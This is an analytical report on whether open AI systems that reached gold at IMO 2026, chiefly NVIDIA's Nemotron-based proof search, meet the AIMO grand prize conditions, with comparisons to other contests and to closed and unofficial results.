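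Making teams share their methods before they know whether they will be paid stops them from using the contest to get a free independent score and then withdrawing. It also gives the public methods from teams that didn't win, including ideas that might work well in another system. The disadvantage is that a team may give up its secrets and receive no prize money.

Suppose secrecy is worth $1 million to a company, and it has a 10% chance of winning $5 million. If it has to publish only when it wins, it gains $4 million one time in ten, for an average gain of $400,000. If it has to publish before it sees the result, it always loses the $1 million and has the same chance of winning the $5 million, for an average loss of $500,000. It would need a 20% chance of winning to break even. The later deadline in AIMO's design principles is therefore more attractive to companies that benefit from secrecy.

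ARC Prize also pays entrants for sharing their solutions partway through the contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced $37,500 in awards for the best open-source solutions by the end of June, and first place went to Tufa Labs for a program built on a small open-source model. Private models can't enter the contest because programs run without internet access. In 2025 ARC Prize scored such models on a separate leaderboard, with different hidden problems and no prize money.

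The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, set looser conditions when it added a track for AI models in August 2026. An organisation could enter up to three models, one of which could be entirely private. The private model received a rank for reference but could not win an award. Models behind a paid public service could win one if the jury could reproduce their results. No organisation had to publish its models' parameters, and the awards were certificates.

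This design lets readers compare private and open systems on the same tasks, which AIMO's contests don't do, but it gives other developers much less to build on. IOAI's *AI Model Track* explains that teams that wanted medals had to give the jury detailed records of their runs, in confidence. Teams could also see their results before deciding whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym. Choosing a pseudonym ruled out a medal, but a famous company with a poor result might gladly accept that. The named results will therefore tend to look better than the full set.

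### What would settle the argument

The strongest reason to keep AIMO's rule would be evidence that it produces sharing that would not otherwise happen. The models that entrants start from are poor evidence, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI had already released them to everyone. NVIDIA's releases are not much better, because it had other reasons to publish. The best evidence is the material that teams produce around the starting models, such as the detailed training reports from winning teams that Štefánik and colleagues describe as a new condition of taking part in AIMO. Few teams would write such reports unprompted. AIMO could ask prizewinners whether they would have published their data and code anyway.

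The rule has had much less effect on companies with the best private models. OpenAI and Google have had gold-level systems since 2025 and have not opened them to compete for the prize. This is an imperfect test, since they would also have had to enter an AIMO-approved competition. If a company published such a model and named the prize as a reason, critics would have to take the incentive more seriously.

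The other main question is whether the rule excludes the systems most worth measuring, as it clearly did in 2025. In *AIMO Remarks*, Frieder (2025) argued that open models were rapidly catching up on tasks where researchers agreed about what to measure. The IMO results since then partly support him, though the two private systems solved five problems in 2025 and NVIDIA's open system solved four in 2026, when the gold cutoff was lower. If the gap keeps closing, the exclusion will matter less each year.

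AIMO can also test private models without paying for them, as it did with o3-preview. Doing so alongside each contest would answer much of the objection. However, the companies would have to cooperate, and if they ran the models on their own servers, AIMO could no longer treat the test problems as secret.

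## Whether the open systems that reached gold in 2026 meet the conditions

The first AI systems to reach gold standard at the IMO were closed. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly that year's gold cutoff, according to *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, while Google's score was officially certified, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

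Neither company could claim the grand prize, because both kept their models private and AIMO had not announced that the IMO was an approved competition. NVIDIA did not face the first obstacle in 2026, because it published the system it had entered.

### How NVIDIA's system finds a proof

The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's open-weight language model. The first is the unmodified general release. NVIDIA trained the second on 414,890 examples of proofs, corrections and assessments that it built with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. NVIDIA trained the third by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes proofs and gets a reward for good ones. The system has no formal prover, outside tools or internet access.

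Moshkov and colleagues give each problem up to eight rounds. In the first round, the three versions together write 384 proofs, following eight sets of instructions. One set tells the model to start with smaller lemmas, and another tells it to look for counterexamples. Each of the two specially trained versions then marks every proof eight times. They give 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with fatal errors, and they describe any errors they find.

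If all 16 marks are 1, the system accepts the proof and stops searching at the end of the round. Otherwise it takes up to 16 of the best proofs so far, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and prompts all three versions to correct the proofs. That produces another 192 proofs to mark.

In a test on 300 proofs, the rule requiring all 16 marks rejected 81% of those that a jury of three closed models considered correct, but accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones. Accepting proofs with 14 good marks raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%. The stricter rule makes sense because accepting a bad proof ends the search, while a good proof that is rejected stays in the pool, where the system can improve or submit it later.

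Using several versions of the model helped more than making extra attempts with one. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, doubling the reinforcement-trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the jury's total from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the version trained on examples instead used about as much compute and raised the total to 159.

By the end of the search, a problem has up to three finalist proofs, one from each version. All three versions mark each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of zero to seven. The system submits the proof with the highest average, or the shorter one if there is a tie.

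Official IMO graders gave the system full marks on the first two problems of each paper and one point on each paper's last problem (problems 3 and 6). Its total was 30, against a gold cutoff of 29. Under the IMO Grand Challenge's all-or-nothing marking, it would have lost the two points for partial solutions, scored 28 and missed gold.

The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, and the closed-model jury that marked the proofs after the contest gave roughly the same score. Despite this agreement, both sets of AI judges overrated the proofs for problems 3 and 6.

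### The grand prize conditions, clause by clause

| Condition | NVIDIA's entry | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the format contestants receive | The organisers' text, in LaTeX | Yes |
| Solutions that people can read | Proofs in ordinary language | Yes |
| Expert grading by Olympiad criteria | Official IMO graders | Yes |
| Performance equivalent to gold | 30 points, with a cutoff of 29 | Yes, by one point |
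| Public parameters, data and code | Released for the team's own training | Probably |
| AIMO-approved competition | No announced approval | No |

Mathematicians write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code, so putting the problems in it hardly changes them. DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 would have had more trouble with this condition. People had to translate the problems for it beforehand, and it took up to three days to solve some of them, according to a passage Willison quotes on his weblog. NVIDIA's system found all the proofs it submitted within 100 minutes of the start of each paper.

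NVIDIA released the parameters of both specially trained versions, the examples and problems used to train them, the code for training them and running the search, and the six proofs. The data licence allows anyone to reuse the data with credit. The release does not include the data NVIDIA originally used to build Nemotron 3 Ultra.

NVIDIA made the starting model itself so, unlike a small team, it can't say that it never had the original data. If AIMO applied the AIMO1 rule to the grand prize, it would have to decide whether "the team's data" means only the data for the Olympiad training or everything the company used. NVIDIA has done enough to satisfy the narrower reading.

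### Whether a release after the contest is soon enough

NVIDIA's report on the system dates from September 2026, about two months after the contest. The strict launch wording in XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* requires a model to be public when it enters, so the entry fails that condition if the specially trained versions first became public in September. The general release of Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't change this, because the entry depended on all three versions.

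The later wording from XTX Markets and the third design principle from AIMO Prize are easier to satisfy because their only deadline is the award. AIMO has not made the award, so a release in September meets that deadline.

The Oxford Mathematical Institute gave another version of the conditions when it announced the fund, saying the prize would go to the first publicly shared model "capable of achieving a gold medal". This wording doesn't mention entering a competition, so NVIDIA's late release would satisfy it, but NVIDIA might not be first. A reader commenting on *deepseek v3 2 is okay and cheap but slow* thought that DeepSeek had already released the first publicly available system capable of IMO gold with ordinary-language proofs. The Oxford notice only summarized somebody else's prize, so it would be a poor basis for a claim, but it shows how much the requirement to compete matters.

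### The missing approval

By early December 2026, neither AIMO nor XTX Markets had publicly announced a grand prize winner or named the 2026 IMO as an approved competition. No entrant had publicly claimed the $5 million. NII's notice for its July event with AIMO's organisers lists winners of the smaller prizes and mentions no grand prize award.

NVIDIA clearly fails this condition, and doing better mathematics would not have changed that. Official IMO grading is about the best possible evidence of gold standard, but it doesn't replace AIMO's approval.

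The design principles don't explicitly forbid AIMO from approving IMO 2026 after the fact. But if AIMO did so, any other developer that had reached gold there could publish its model before the award and claim to have qualified at the same time as NVIDIA, perhaps with a higher score. If AIMO also approved IMO 2025, Google could publish its 2025 system and claim to have been first. AIMO would do better to name a competition in advance.

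The June 2026 contest has six IMO-style problems and expert grading, which make it an obvious candidate for awarding the grand prize. AIMO Prize did not say in its announcement whether a gold-level score there would win it. NVIDIA couldn't have entered its Nemotron system in any case, because Nemotron is not one of the three permitted model families.

NVIDIA's system also could not have entered AIMO3, which limited each entrant to one H100 processor for five hours. Its full IMO run generated about 2.31 billion tokens and took about 4,800 GPU-hours on GB200s, a newer and faster type of processor. That is an average of more than 500 processors running for the full length of both papers. Per problem, NVIDIA used about 8,000 times as many processor-hours as an AIMO3 entry could.

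Much of that work added nothing to the score. After 1,464 GPU-hours, the system had found all six proofs it submitted, and it used the rest to finish rounds already under way and look for better answers to problems 3 and 6. But even the proof that needed the least compute, for problem 1, took 11.7 GPU-hours, more than twice the limit for all 50 problems in AIMO3. *SFT as Behavioral Regularization* (Fidaner, 2026) describes an AIMO3 entry that spent at most 15 minutes, or a quarter of a GPU-hour, on any problem.

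The model would not have fitted on the Kaggle machine either. Even at four bits each, its 550 billion parameters would need about 275 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80. If AIMO wants systems like this one to compete for the grand prize, it will have to let entrants use their own hardware or pay for much larger machines.

### Open models without official marks

Other developers and researchers ran open models on the 2026 problems outside the official event. Their scores match or exceed NVIDIA's, but the evidence for them is weaker.

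Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved all six problems. They ran the model inside a program with separate roles. A worker writes a proof, and a reviewer compares it with the original problem without seeing the worker's private reasoning. A checking program then confirms that the worker proved the right theorem using only permitted axioms, and Lean's kernel verifies the proof. The worker revises its proof until it passes or the run reaches its limits.

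No IMO grader marked these solutions. A proof earned full credit if it passed the checks and no credit otherwise. This is stricter than human marking in one way, because human graders can miss gaps that Lean would detect. But the team used versions of the problems that Axiom Math, another AI developer, had translated into Lean. AIMO requires models to work from the same text as the contestants and to write proofs for people, so this run fails the first principle even if the proofs are sound. It is much closer to meeting the requirements of the IMO Grand Challenge.

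The run also took place after the contest, when the problems were already public. Zhang and colleagues say there was no leakage, meaning the models had not seen the answers. An official entry depends less on such assurances because its developers must submit it before solutions circulate. Kimi K3's parameters were on Hugging Face by October, but that doesn't show whether they were public when students sat the papers in July.

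DeepSeek V4 Flash's claim to gold cost less to produce but is less certain. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, gave eight models the six problems and told each to submit its strongest complete solution. In Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points at about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Cline arranged its own grading, using anonymised solutions, a marking scheme and reference solutions.

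Anonymous marking prevents favouritism towards a famous model, and a marking scheme helps with partial credit, but neither makes the marks official. DeepSeek scored 30, and a score of 28 would have meant silver. NVIDIA's AI judges were about two points too generous on the same six problems, though they had no reference solutions. DeepSeek's score is good evidence that a cheap open model was close to gold standard, but official coordinators could easily have marked it below gold.

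V4 Flash's parameters were very probably public before the contest, because the makers of FM-Pochi had already finished using it to train their own model. If so, V4 Flash meets the strict launch wording on sharing better than NVIDIA's system does. But DeepSeek did not enter it in an approved competition, and another company can't enter it on DeepSeek's behalf by testing it afterwards.

### The perfect scores

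Two Chinese companies did much better than NVIDIA at IMO 2026. *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026), an AFP story published by ABC Color, reported that Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu both achieved perfect scores. Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, used a model called dots-note-3.0, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

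Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating the company on "a perfect score of 42 points". Huawei's evidence on grading and the gold standard is therefore at least as strong as NVIDIA's, and its score is 12 points higher.

Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu can win the grand prize unless it publishes its system. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes Huawei's entry as an agent tuned specially for the contest, not a general-purpose model. It could turn problems into formal statements and use outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing. The article mentions trials of some of the technology in education and scientific computing, but no release of the agent. Xiaohongshu's position is less clear, and a perfect score is not evidence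 that anyone can download dots-note-3.0.

### Sharing without the prize, and what openness costs

The open releases of 2026 support the critics who doubt that the prize is what makes developers share. Moonshot, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all published model parameters without receiving the $5 million. Moshkov and colleagues mention the AIMO Prize in a footnote, but they say they released their work so that others could reproduce and extend it. They also relied on DeepSeek's open work, modelling their search on its published method, building training examples with one of its models and using another to judge proofs when choosing problems for reinforcement learning.

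The prize may still encourage developers to publish more than parameters. Developers release training examples and detailed accounts of computing costs, as NVIDIA did, much less often than downloadable models, and a small team would have less reason than NVIDIA to prepare them for free. Huawei had no clear way to win the money even if it had wanted to publish, because AIMO had not approved the event where Huawei got its perfect score. Its apparent decision not to release the agent is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a real offer.

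Whether open systems perform worse depends on which results one compares. Under official marking, Huawei scored 42 and NVIDIA 30, a gap of almost two full problems. But Huawei used outside tools and NVIDIA did not, so openness may not explain much of the difference. NVIDIA's system kept running after the deadline and, after nearly eight and a half hours, found a better answer to problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave that answer four points out of seven, which would have raised NVIDIA's total to 33.

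The gap disappears in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Kimi K3 and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol both solved all six IMO problems in the same program, and they scored 97.1 and 97.2 out of 100 on the 2026 chemistry Olympiad. Two perfect IMO scores don't show which model is better, so a closed model might still be ahead on harder mathematics. That hardly matters for the grand prize, which requires a gold-medal score but not first place.

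The loss in score looks larger for fully open models, judging by FM-Pochi's 21 points, though its small size may explain much of that. If AIMO restricts the grand prize to the model families it allowed in June, it could wait considerably longer for a winner than if it accepts open-weight models.
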